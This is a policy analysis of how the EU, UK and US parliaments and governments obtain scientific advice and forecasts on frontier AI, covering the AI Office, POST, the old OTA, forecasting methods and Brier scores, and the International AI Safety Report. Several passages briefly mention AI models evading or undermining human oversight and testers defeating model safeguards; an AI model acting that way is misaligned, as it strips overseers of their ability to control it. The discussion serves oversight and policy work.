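The EU has published nothing like AISI's trends report. Its nearest equivalent is a "stocktaking" of technological developments, which the AI Office presented on November 16, 2026 to the Advisory Forum, a body of companies, academics and civil society groups. It covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The AI Board heard a stocktaking two days later. The Commission does not appear to have published either presentation, so outsiders can't check the data or tell how much of it came from the office's own tests.

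The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, runs the panel's secretariat together with the AI Office. It has also studied which models should count as general-purpose, and the AI Office planned to use the results, according to a Commission Q&A. That work helps officials apply the Act, but it doesn't show how fast the models are improving.

Several other EU publications are about managing or testing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, is a legal analysis of who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* is the AI Office's report on a workshop about what outside testers should have to prove about their skills and independence. These publications are useful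 to compliance staff, but they would not help a minister decide whether the risk from cyber attacks has doubled since last year.

This is a weakness in a system that depends on classification. The Commission has to keep the computing threshold up to date and recognize models that fall below it but are as capable as those above it. It could use the work of outside groups, and it has already hired METR and other specialists to help spot signs of models evading human oversight, as The Irish Times (2026) reported. But developers who face fines will challenge the evidence, and the Commission will be better able to defend its decisions if it has its own measurements.

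### Part-time experts or permanent staff?

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the enforcement powers began, and the New York Times put its AI safety unit at about 40 in September, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. AISI, which enforces no law, has more than twice as many technical staff. A panel of 60 experts makes the EU look better equipped than it is, because the members have other jobs. If each gives one day a month, the panel does about as much work as three full-time employees, and even at three days each it would do only as much as nine.

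The case for the panel therefore has to rest on what its members can do that employees can't. First, they can bring in rare knowledge. The Commission would struggle to recruit Bengio as a civil servant, and it wouldn't have enough questions about, say, protein design models to keep a full-time specialist busy. A panel is a cheap way to have such people available.

It can also tell officials things they might not want to hear, because its members are not allowed to take instructions from anyone. AI Office staff, by contrast, work for a Commission that worries about Europe's competitiveness and its relations with Washington. An alert at least forces the AI Office to make a decision. AISI's staff have no equivalent right to make a British minister respond.

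But the panel's independence is limited in practice. The Commission appoints its members and its chair, officials provide its secretariat, and the AI Office decides whether it sees confidential documents. Members are paid as rapporteurs or contributors on tasks the AI Office has requested, but apparently not for preparing alerts on their own initiative, which is the work where independence matters most.

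Permanent staff are better at nearly everything else. They can work quickly, rerun the same tests on each new model, learn how a developer's systems work and spend weeks on elicitation. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained after the summer's incidents that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such fast changes, and a committee that meets every few months will not make the Commission faster.

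The Commission's strongest reason to hire is the need to verify what developers tell it. Developers report their own training compute, and their most demanding duties depend on what they declare. Uuk noted that The Future Society and other groups, in an open letter to EU leaders in November, asked for the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. Part-time experts could design those checks, but they could not carry them out for every large model on the market. If the Commission can afford only one improvement, it should probably hire another 30 or 40 evaluators before it expands the panel's role.

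Making the panel more useful would cost far less. The Commission could pay members for preparing any alert that wins a majority, and let all voting members read a confidential summary of the evidence. It could also require the AI Office to explain in writing why it has closed an alert, as the Office must when it refuses a request for documents.

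## Scientific advice to parliaments on frontier AI

AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office are all part of the executive. The legislators who oversee them also need to understand AI, and several parliaments have their own science offices to help. These offices mostly summarize other people's evidence, and none appears to test frontier models.

### Why legislatures want separate advice

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that congressional committees too often took expert advice from the scientists who had conceived a program and would spend the money. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, from the Congressional Research Service, collects several such complaints. Representative Chuck Mosher said in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the experts in executive agencies.

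Suppose a minister tells a parliamentary committee that AISI has tested a new model and that the risk is manageable. AISI is part of the government, so the committee has only the government's word on what the tests found and whether the government is doing enough in response. An independent adviser could point out, for example, that the tests did not cover biology, or that the minister had left out how easily the testers got past the safeguards.

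Lobbyists for AI developers are also offering draft bills to members of Congress, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026). One bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Without technical advice, a member might not see that the government would probably almost never be able to meet this standard before a release. A test can show that a model is able to attack a network, but it can hardly ever show that somebody is about to use it for that.

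### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get early notice of the benefits and harms of new technology. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly by party, sat on its board. Committee chairs and the board could request studies. For each study, the staff hired contractors for parts of the research, put experts and interest groups who disagreed on the same advisory panel, and wrote a report that set out options without recommending one. OTA produced about 750 reports and papers.

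The law barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities. But executive agencies had to give it information on request, and its board could subpoena documents by majority vote.

Critics most often complained that OTA was too slow. Its reports could take 18 months or more, and some came out after Congress had decided. OTA also gave briefings and testimony while it was working on them, which helped the committees that asked for them.

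Others accused OTA of bias. An office that tells Congress a president's favorite project won't work will be accused of bias even if it is right. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper on President Reagan's missile defense plan, and OTA refused. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) treats this as a test that OTA passed, and notes that by 1988 an Associated Press headline called it a "nonpartisan player". That same year Senator Jesse Helms called its work on missile defense "pernicious and distorted".

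Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections and stopped OTA's funding the next year. Their main argument was that OTA duplicated work done elsewhere. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes a Senate Republican committee's view that the Congressional Research Service (CRS) could probably take over many of OTA's duties. Ron Packard, who made the case in the House, admitted that OTA had done a good job.

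The Federation of American Scientists instead argues that OTA closed because too few members ever used it. This fits the rules for requesting a study. Most of the 535 members of Congress were neither committee chairs nor on the board, so they could not start one themselves and had little reason to defend the office.

Congress never repealed the law that set up OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it and appointing a board. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to do this, but the final budget left it out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has built up a science team to fill the gap. The argument that a new office would duplicate existing work is therefore stronger than it was in 1995.

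On October 29, 2026, four Democrats and one Republican introduced the latest bill, which would create a Congressional Office of Technology. Its lead sponsor, Mark Takano, said that Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future" (U.S. Representative Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). The office would have to answer questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists and engineers from universities or industry for up to a year (Will, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, 2026).

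The two-week deadline is a direct response to the complaints about OTA's speed, but the bill does not specify a budget. The most recent funding request was for $6 million, enough for 24 people at $250,000 each, while OTA had up to 143 staff, plus contractors. The bill also had only about two months left to pass, and earlier ones like it never advanced.

### How the present offices work

| Office | Who chooses the topics | Who does the research |
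|---|---|---|
| UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) | Its head and authors, advised by a board of members and scientists | Staff and visiting PhD students |
| GAO's science team | Mainly Congress, through laws and committee requests | Permanent staff, with outside experts |
| CRS | Members and committees, through their questions, and its own analysts | Permanent analysts |
| European Parliament's STOA panel | The members of parliament on the panel | Mostly outside researchers under contract |
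| Germany's TAB | The Bundestag's research committee | Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and its partners |
| France's OPECST | Committees and leaders of both chambers | Deputies and senators, supported by staff |

POST has published the most detail about its methods. Its head says it has only 13 permanent staff and can produce about 30 major briefings a year (Bennett, 2026, *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*). Members, staff and the board suggest topics. POST then asks whether a briefing would help parliament do its work, whether the timing is right, whether its approach would add anything, and whether one of the parliamentary libraries has already covered the subject.

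A typical briefing takes three to six months. POST first announces the project and invites experts to send in evidence, usually over six to eight weeks. A PhD student on a 13-week placement then does most of the research and drafting. In the first three weeks, the student settles the scope and reads the main literature. Up to 15 interviews take place between weeks two and five, and a first draft is due by week eight.

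Two colleagues check the draft for impartiality and clarity. It goes to outside reviewers by week ten. They include academics, interest groups and the government department concerned, and they have ten working days to review it. The head of POST reads it in week 13. The main text can't exceed 3,600 words. POST does not add conclusions or recommendations of its own.

Sending drafts to the department is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it means that a briefing that criticizes AISI's work would go to the government for comment before most members of parliament could read it. The exceptions are the members on POST's board, which reviews drafts at the same stage. POST has editorial independence, so it does not have to accept the comments.

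Members get the briefings through the POST website, internal newsletters and printed copies in the parliamentary libraries. They can also ask POST confidential questions about a recent briefing, or ask for an introduction to an outside expert. Between January and July 2025, POST's research was used in 54 debates, committee reports and library briefings. Three members cited it in one debate on AI in schools.

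GAO's science team is larger, with 49 analysts in 2019 and plans to grow to 140. Its full technology assessments are closer to OTA's, and Congress has directed this work mostly through instructions attached to budget bills. Congress wanted the first assessment, on biometrics at the border, by June 2002, and GAO published it that November. GAO also publishes two-page "spotlights" on new technologies. CRS spends much of its time answering individual members' questions, so a junior member of the minority party can get help without persuading a committee chair.

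The European offices differ mainly in how close they are to politicians. OPECST's members lead the inquiries and put their names to the reports, so at least a few legislators know each subject well. This also makes the reports more political. TAB's researchers work outside parliament, so they can draw on a whole institute, but they have less daily contact with members. STOA is somewhere in between, with politicians choosing the subjects, officials in the European Parliament's research service managing the projects, and contractors usually writing the studies.

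### What they have published on AI

POST published a general explainer on AI in December 2023 and said then that experts disagreed about whether, how and when future forms of AI would be possible. It published a briefing on AI policy in January 2024 and one on AI's effects on society that May, according to POST's *Ansh Bhatnagar* author page.

Since then POST has mostly covered particular uses and effects of AI. Of 15 consecutive full briefings that POST listed between September 2025 and April 2026, one was about AI and employment and another was about data centers. Of 15 consecutive items of all kinds that it listed from May to July 2026, one was about AI for cyber resilience and another was about software that estimates people's ages from their faces. None of these 30 titles is about what frontier models can do in general, although Mythos Preview completed a whole simulated network attack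 in April.

The cyber item was a "rapid response", a short article for subjects that change quickly. It covered how AI could help organizations withstand attacks and described the damage done by recent ones, such as the theft of nearly two million people's details from Morocco's social security fund in 2025. This is useful background for a member whose local hospital has been hacked, but it doesn't show how much attackers' tools have improved since last year.

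The parliamentary libraries can move faster. The House of Lords Library wrote a briefing on loss of control for a debate on January 8, 2026. The briefing cited AISI's trends report, published just three weeks before the debate. It distinguished passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising AI properly because it is too fast or they trust it too much, from active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. It found that experts agreed current systems could not undermine human control but disagreed about when, if ever, that would become a serious risk.

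The briefing is clear and balanced, and members could read it in 15 minutes. But much of its evidence came from the government. It relied on AISI for what models could do, on MI5 for the threat, and on GO-Science's 2023 paper for how uncertain experts were. GO-Science also cited POST in its own AI scenarios. Even if an independent office chooses and explains evidence fairly, members can't check the government's account if the government produced most of the evidence.

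In the United States, GAO's two-page summary *AI Agents* (2025) told Congress that agents were limited to specific purposes, such as software development, and warned of misuse, unintended consequences and job losses. When it was published in September 2025, the only outside work it listed as a reference was already 11 months old. Seven months later, agents could carry out a 32-step network attack in a simulation, so a member of Congress still relying on the summary would have been misled.

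GAO comes closest to tracking AI over time. It has published at least four reports in a series on generative AI. The fourth looked at 12 federal agencies that had reported using the technology in 2023 or 2024, including what they used it for and what problems they had. But the reports address different questions, and the fourth measured the government's use of AI rather than the progress of the models. GAO's horizon scanning, which GAO (2026) lists among its strengths, is broader still.

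POST's *Editorial policy* says it does not normally update its publications, though it may do so when it has the resources. This is reasonable for slow-changing subjects such as landfill sites, but it makes frontier AI harder to track, because 13 weeks of work is a long time in that field. At AISI's faster doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows by more than half in 13 weeks, and would grow 14-fold over the 18 months that some OTA reports took.

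A parliamentary office could track AI without any special access. It could choose ten questions, such as how long a task the best models can complete and how far open-weight models trail them, and update the answers every three months in the same format. Most of the work would go into the first edition.

Members get more advice than published briefings show. The House of Commons Library answers thousands of confidential questions a year, and some of them must be about AI. Committees also question officials directly. The Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre* (2026) shows that its chair wrote to the center about frontier models on June 25, 2026. The committee published the letter ten weeks later.

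### Briefing members on a model released last week

In this invented example, a company releases a model called Rowan and reports that it completed a simulated network attack in eight of ten attempts. A committee will question the minister for AI nine days later, and its members want to know how worried they should be.

POST would probably pass this request to the library or suggest an outside expert, because it doesn't usually answer questions that go beyond its recent publications. Suppose one analyst at the library takes it on, with a paid subscription to Rowan but no access to unpublished test results.

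The analyst starts with the company's own report. Eight successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 44% and 97%, so members have little evidence that Rowan is better than an older model that succeeded six times. The analyst also checks whether anyone was defending the network and whether the company had switched off Rowan's safeguards.

The subscription lets the analyst check whether Rowan summarizes a bill accurately, but it is less useful for testing Rowan's safeguards. If Rowan refuses to write an attack program for the analyst, that shows only that the safeguards stopped one amateur, and a skilled attacker might still get past them in an hour.

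Next the analyst calls three specialists and asks each of them who funds their work and what evidence would change their mind. One of them may have tested Rowan before its release under a confidentiality agreement, in which case they will offer only general remarks.

The result is a two-page note that separates what outsiders have confirmed from what only the company says. Its most useful part is probably a list of questions for the minister, and the committee would learn something even from a refusal to answer. The questions are whether AISI tested Rowan before its release and for how long, whether AISI defeated the safeguards, and whether the company changed anything as a result.

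An able analyst could do all this in a week, so an office can give advice quickly without testing any models. But the analyst can't tell members whether the minister's answers are complete. If AISI found a serious weakness and the minister called the tests "reassuring", the analyst would have no way to know about the weakness.

A two-week deadline like the one in the American bill would suit such a note but not a POST-style briefing, because the outside reviewers alone have ten working days. The new office would need to produce both quick notes marked as provisional and slower, properly reviewed reports. If it presented both as equally reliable, one bad mistake in a quick note could revive the old charge of bias.

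### Technical staff or access to test results?

In the weeks before the new bill, Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, and Tudor (2026), in *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, argued for rebuilding Congress's own expertise. Supporters still have to decide what the experts would do. They could test models, interpret other people's tests, or inspect results the government keeps private.

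Building a parliamentary test laboratory would be a poor use of money. AISI needs £60 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and developers have little reason to give a second body in the same country early access to their models. A parliamentary laboratory could also fall behind within months after a single budget cut. GAO's Innovation Lab has a "sandbox" for trying out new uses of AI, but it cannot replace a team that can measure whether a model helps someone make a pathogen.

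Hiring people who can interpret tests is much cheaper. Two more permanent specialists would increase POST's staff by about 15%. POST already has a research lead for AI, a university researcher who spends three days a week in parliament. The American bill would similarly use borrowed staff, for up to a year. They would bring recent knowledge but leave just as they had learned what members need, and an engineer on leave from an AI company would have a conflict of interest. A small permanent team would be better at following the subject from one model to the next, and borrowed experts could help it with particular questions.

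Access to test results would add the most, because it is the one thing analysts can't get from reading and phone calls. In the United States, GAO already has a general legal right to see executive agencies' records. It could review CAISI's tests and tell Congress whether public statements match them, which matters more now that the center has stopped publishing its research. A revived OTA could use its old power to request information from agencies, if Congress kept that part of the law.

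Britain would need a new arrangement. In January 2025 the government said it intended to give AISI a basis in law, according to the House of Lords Library, but it has not yet done so. If ministers bring a bill forward, members could add a duty to give a few cleared parliamentary staff a confidential summary of each test. The European Parliament could start more simply by asking for the stocktaking of AI developments that the Commission presented to its advisory bodies in November.

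The main objection to giving parliament's advisers summaries of test results is that developers might cooperate less. British and American testing depends on voluntary agreements, and a company may hold back a model if it thinks members will use the results to attack it in a speech. That risk is real, but parliaments can reduce it. The summaries could leave out the details of dangerous tasks, go to two or three named people, and arrive only after the model is on sale. If a company still refused to share that much, members would learn how fragile the voluntary system is.

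A new advisory team won't help if members don't ask for its advice, so it should take questions from any member, not only committee chairs, and offer a short briefing whenever an important model comes out. The Office of Technology Assessment's reports were often good, but most members of Congress didn't use its work and so could do without the office.

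## Governments commissioning forecasts and trend analysis

Parliaments get much of their evidence on AI from the executive, which pays outsiders for some of it. Since 2023 the British government has published notices for at least nine contracts on AI trends and risks. Only one notice mentions forecasting, and that contract cost £66,201, about 0.1% of AISI's 2025/26 budget. Officials have mostly bought reviews, data and methods, which rarely contain a probability that anyone could check later.

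### Ways to get an outside view

| Route | What officials get | Who normally controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | A quick answer from a supplier they have picked | The buyer |
| Competitive tender | The same, after suppliers compete on price and quality | The buyer |
| Grant | A study that researchers have largely designed themselves | The researchers |
| Expert survey | The range of opinion in a field | Whoever runs the survey |
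| Forecasting tournament | Many probabilities, and a record of who has been right | The organizer |
| Synthesis report | A judgment on what the existing evidence supports | The scientists, if their terms say so |

British officials can award a contract without competition if they explain why only one supplier will do. They did this when they paid SaferAI, a French group, £63,543 to review AISI's methods of assessing risk, according to DSIT's *Justification* (2025). DSIT held a small competition for a model of Britain's future supply of and demand for computing. McKinsey won and received £204,000 for less than eight weeks' work (DSIT, 2025).

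Suppliers can bargain over publication. According to its *Funders* page, Epoch AI asks for full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It prefers public projects but makes exceptions, for example when it advises governments on sensitive topics. Epoch AI also sells one-hour calls with an analyst, which it schedules within four business days. An official could use a call to check a company's claims about a new model before a minister has to respond, and the public would probably never hear about it.

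### From a question to a probability

Forecasters need a question that somebody can later settle. "Will open-weight models become dangerous?" is too vague. A better question is "Will AISI report before July 1, 2027 that an open-weight model has finished The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated network attack, in at least half of its attempts?" It specifies a source, a deadline and a threshold, but the answer will be no if AISI never runs the test or keeps the result private. Forecasters have to allow for that as well as for progress in AI.

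One common way to collect the estimates is the IDEA protocol, which stands for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". Participants usually study the question and make a first estimate alone, so that one confident speaker doesn't sway everybody. They then compare reasons and revise their estimates in private, and the organizer combines the results.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney used this protocol in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. They brought together six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy for a three-hour workshop and showed them data on comparable past innovations. The group's combined estimate was a 34% chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%. Anderson-Samways and Delaney advised policymakers to prepare for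 both outcomes, which is sensible given such a wide range. No government is known to have commissioned the workshop, but a department could easily run one like it.

Organizers can combine estimates in several ways. Suppose five forecasters answer the question about The Last Ones with 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 20%. The mean is 64% and the median is 70%. The organizer could instead convert each probability to odds, take the geometric mean and convert back, which gives 67%. Some organizers also push the result away from 50%, because each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and so tends to be too cautious. Squaring the odds of the 64% forecast, for instance, raises it to 76%. This helps if the five people have different information, but makes the combined forecast overconfident if they have all read the same Epoch AI chart.

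### How the Brier score works

For a set of forecasts, the Brier score is the average squared gap between probability and outcome:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is its outcome, 1 or 0. In this invented example, a government analyst and a crowd answer the same four questions:

| Event happened? | Analyst | Analyst's score | Crowd | Crowd's score |
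|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| No | 80% | 0.64 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 60% | 0.16 |
| No | 10% | 0.01 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Average | | 0.205 | | 0.113 |

The analyst beat the crowd on two questions but scored worse overall, because one confident mistake accounts for more than three-quarters of the analyst's total. Many platforms report a relative Brier score, which compares a forecaster with the crowd on the same questions. This makes it fairer to compare forecasters who picked hard questions with those who picked easy ones. The analyst's relative score would be about +0.09, and a negative score would mean beating the crowd.

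Forecasters can't improve their expected score by lying. If someone believes the chance is $q$ but reports $p$, the score they should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $p$ equals $q$. A similar calculation shows why organizers average. The crowd's score is always better than its members' average score, by an amount equal to the variance of their estimates. The five forecasters above would average 0.188 if the event happened, while their mean forecast of 64% would score 0.130. If it did not happen, they would average 0.468 and the mean forecast would score 0.410. The gain is 0.058 either way.

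The score is much less useful for rare disasters, which are what a safety institute worries about most. Suppose certain events each have a 5% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 5% while another always says 1%. The first forecaster's expected advantage is only 0.0016 per question, and it would take about 475 independent questions for that advantage to reach twice its standard error. Officials who ask for the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic therefore have to judge forecasters partly by their reasoning and their record on more ordinary questions.

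### Government forecasting platforms

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran the best-known forecasting tournaments from 2011. They were meant to test how accurately crowds forecast geopolitical questions, and organizers posed many questions in quick succession, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*. That is a good way to learn who can forecast, but it favors questions with early answers. The tournaments also mainly produced knowledge about the method rather than about AI. The Federation wants the director of national intelligence to resume this work.

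A forecasting platform that dealt more with AI began as Foretell at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It moved to the University of Maryland as INFER, and RAND, a large policy research organization, took it over in February 2024. Participants were asked for a probability and a written rationale. The RAND Forecasting Initiative worked with US government officials to ask which countries would lead in AI research, microelectronics, software and skilled people. Another set of questions was about whether America's advantage in AI would grow or shrink. These questions could help a trade official more than someone checking whether a new model can help make a pathogen.

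The most detailed AI example concerns lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips. RAND researchers wanted to know how American export controls were changing China's plans to make its own lithography machines, and compared the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND's analysts. In *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024), Ying Yi Dang, a fellow on the project, said the results would "help inform proposed policy actions". Another government client asked about China's AI technology in a set of questions on world security. The overview names no decision that changed because of the forecasts.

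RAND gave priority questions to 50 forecasters with strong records, and they consistently outperformed the rest of the crowd in 2024. This supports the argument in *Asking Better Questions* (Dardaman and Gupta, 2023) that forecasting can identify and verify talent. AI was only one of the 50 forecasters' subjects, so the result does not show how well they did on AI questions.

Britain's platform, Cosmic Bazaar, belongs to the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who oversees standards of analysis in British intelligence. In February 2023, when Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters, INFER (2023) announced that the two programs would answer the same questions and compare results. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *INFER x Cosmic Bazaar Collaboration* page shows that the questions covered biofuels, AI and the future of the internet, and that the people at the top of its ranking had answered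 at most six. Neither side appears to have published the comparison, and six questions would have been too few to show which crowd was better.

RAND has since closed its platform, where 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative scored 298 of those questions. Even across all subjects and seven seasons, that is fewer than the 475 needed to tell the 1% and 5% forecasters apart. RAND still recommends forecasting to intelligence agencies. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents it as a supplement to methods such as scenario planning.

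### What officials have bought

Apart from the contracts for the International AI Safety Report, these are the main documented British purchases:

| Supplier | Dates | Sum | Subject | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | January to March 2024 | £66,201 | AI developments, outcomes and risks | None apparent |
| Epoch AI | Published August 2024 | Not disclosed | Automation of AI research | A full report |
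| Frontier Economics | January 2025 to January 2027 | Up to £3 million | Decided project by project | None apparent |
| McKinsey | February to March 2025 | £204,000 | Computing supply and demand | None apparent |
| SaferAI | Signed October 2025 | £63,543 | AISI's risk assessment methods | None apparent |
| RAND Europe | January to July 2026 | £348,959 | AI risks in critical infrastructure | None apparent |
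| Revelio Labs | 12 months | Up to £80,000 | Workforce data | None apparent |

The Epoch AI study is the only one with a public report. AISI paid for the study because it wanted to learn how AI might automate AI research and how testers could notice in time. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) draws on interviews with eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities. Two expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions within five years, which could automate half or more of their work. Two expected only modest help, and the other four were in between. All eight thought automation during that period would come mainly from engineering tasks such as coding and debugging.

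Owen also showed the eight participants sample tests, such as replacing one component of a model and retraining it. Six of them said that an AI able to pass would automate a substantial share of researchers' hours. AISI could use that finding because it suggests which test results should cause alarm. But the study gives no combined probability, and eight people are too few to represent the field. AISI's only visible use of the study was to repost it on its website. The subject has since become much more urgent, as the AISI directors' letter of November 2026 shows.

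The Rethink Priorities contract is closer to a forecasting commission. DSIT (2024) described the work as "Assessing and forecasting AI developments, outcomes and risks". DSIT first agreed to pay £44,134, then extended the contract and raised the sum by half. Officials must have wanted more of the work, but there is no public record of what Rethink Priorities forecast or whether anyone used the forecasts. In October 2023, DSIT had published a contract notice for a study of how the worldwide spread of AI cyber capabilities would affect national security (*Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security*). There is no public record of that study's findings or use either.

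Later contracts are more practical. DSIT (2026) hired RAND Europe to develop ways for departments and regulators to spot and monitor AI risks in sectors such as energy and water. Many organizations outside government could use these methods, so it would be odd to keep all of them private now that the contract has ended. DSIT bought the Revelio Labs data to strengthen its evidence on how AI affects jobs. DSIT (2025) gave Frontier Economics a contract that lets AISI order up to £3 million of research as needs arise. This saves months of procurement on each order, but outsiders can see only the spending limit, not which questions AISI has asked.

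Some of this work may have shaped decisions in private. Procurement notices record what a department agreed to pay for, but the department has no general duty to disclose what it learned.

Less is public about the European Commission's use of outside forecasts and trend analysis. Epoch AI gave the Commission's AI Office technical consultations in 2026 and lists the office as a client on its *Work with our experts* page. Neither side appears to have published the price, the questions or the advice. The Commission's work with METR is closer to testing than to forecasting.

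Epoch AI's other government clients include DSIT in 2024/25 and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which paid for a study of GPU generations in 2025. Epoch doesn't publish what these clients paid, but the sums are probably small next to its donations. One donor, Coefficient Giving, gave it $22.7 million in October 2026. Governments can therefore read a great deal of trend analysis that philanthropists paid for.

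According to *About FRI*, the Forecasting Research Institute runs panels of experts and skilled forecasters and produces conditional policy forecasts, which estimate what will happen if a government adopts a policy and if it does not. Governments do not appear to have openly bought such forecasts for AI. The institute's chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, whose team won IARPA's first tournament. If a panel put the chance of a major AI-assisted attack on hospitals next year at 6% without a new security rule and 4% with it, a minister could weigh the difference of two percentage points against the cost of the rule. However, only one of the two forecasts could be scored, because the minister would either adopt the rule or not.

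### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for a shared account of the science, and the British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report to provide it. An interim edition came out in May 2024 and the first full edition, with 96 contributors, in January 2025. There have also been shorter updates, including one in November 2025, described in AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. The second full edition came out on February 3, 2026. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

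Over 100 experts worked on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* under Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the EU's scientific panel. The report's advisory panel has one representative from each of 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU (Bengio, 2026). The first full edition's panel had members from 30 countries, and the American member was a Commerce Department official.

Britain pays for the work through Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec. DSIT's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) dates the first contract, for £200,000, to August 2024, three months after the interim edition came out. The second, for the 2025/26 round, was for £720,000 and covered writers, designers and proofreaders. DSIT gave Mila both contracts without competition. In its *International Resource* (2025), DSIT argued for doing so in the second case because the writers had to be accountable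 to Bengio.

The experts' control over the text is fairly well protected. Ministers appoint the chair, who sets the final scope, chooses the writers and manages the drafting. UK AISI hosts the secretariat, which gives operational support, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the experts had full discretion over the content. Ministers influence the report mainly through their choice of chair. They extended Bengio's appointment by only 12 months for the 2026 edition, so they could replace a chair whose conclusions they disliked, though other governments would notice.

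Outside forecasting groups have supplied evidence for the report and helped write it. The 2025 writing group included Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, while most of the others came from universities and research institutes (Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025). Britain therefore got the judgment of leading trend analysts without a separate contract with Epoch AI, but the report is not an independent check on Epoch AI's work.

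The 2026 edition was written for officials who face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may lock in measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may already have happened. The report makes no policy recommendations. It concludes that AI progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue or speed up, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *International AI safety report 2026*. GO-Science used the same three paths in its scenarios four months later. Estimates of how likely each path is could make both the report and the scenarios more useful.

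They could do so cheaply. Paying 100 contributors £150 an hour to spend three hours each answering ten dated questions would cost £45,000, about 6% of the last contract. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records that its experts still disagreed on several questions, minor and major. Publishing every answer without names would show how far apart contributors are, which a single average can't do. Anonymity would also help those who might worry about embarrassing themselves.

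The report has reached governments. Australia, for example, has a page about it that names the country's panel member and the Australian groups that contributed. Decisions that a government has openly based on the report are much harder to find. That is a high standard for a document meant to inform everyone, and the report may be valuable partly because it gives officials from different countries the same facts before they negotiate.

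### The American president's request

In autumn 2026 President Trump commissioned a separate report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to the White House. The Associated Press story reporting this, which ABC News published on November 8, includes no deadline, budget or list of questions, and the council does not appear to have published anything yet.

The council is a group of outside advisers whom the president appoints. It can draw on people whom a $10 million testing center could never hire, and its report will probably get more attention in the White House than the center's test results. But the request for the report came in a statement that also promised continued American leadership in AI, so members may feel pressure to play down risks that would justify slowing development. They could make the report easier to check by attaching dates and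 probabilities to its main warnings. They could also consult the forecasters who used RAND's platform before RAND closed it, since RAND has kept a public record of their accuracy.

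## How much official assessments use outside groups' data, methods and people

Governments have bought few forecasts of AI, but their officials use a lot of outside work they didn't pay for. Nine of the 37 references in AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report are to work by groups that track AI trends, and AISI used METR's method for its best-known trend line. CAISI cited no such group when it assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July 2026, but outsiders had built four of the nine capability tests it used.

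### Four kinds of reliance

Official assessments rely on outside groups most visibly for data. Few developers publish how much computing power they used to train a model, so officials often use estimates from Epoch AI. Officials can't check these estimates without the developers' records, and they would have no new ones if Epoch AI stopped publishing.

Officials can run a borrowed method themselves. AISI took METR's way of calculating a time horizon but applied it to its own tasks and test results. If METR closed tomorrow, AISI could keep its trend line going. The danger is that a flaw in the method would affect both groups. Suppose two groups each estimate a doubling time, with the same typical error $\sigma$. The typical error of their average is

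$$\sigma_{avg} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If each group is typically off by two months and the errors are unrelated, the average is off by 1.4 months. If the correlation is 0.8 because both groups use the same method, the average is off by 1.9 months, so the second estimate has added almost nothing.

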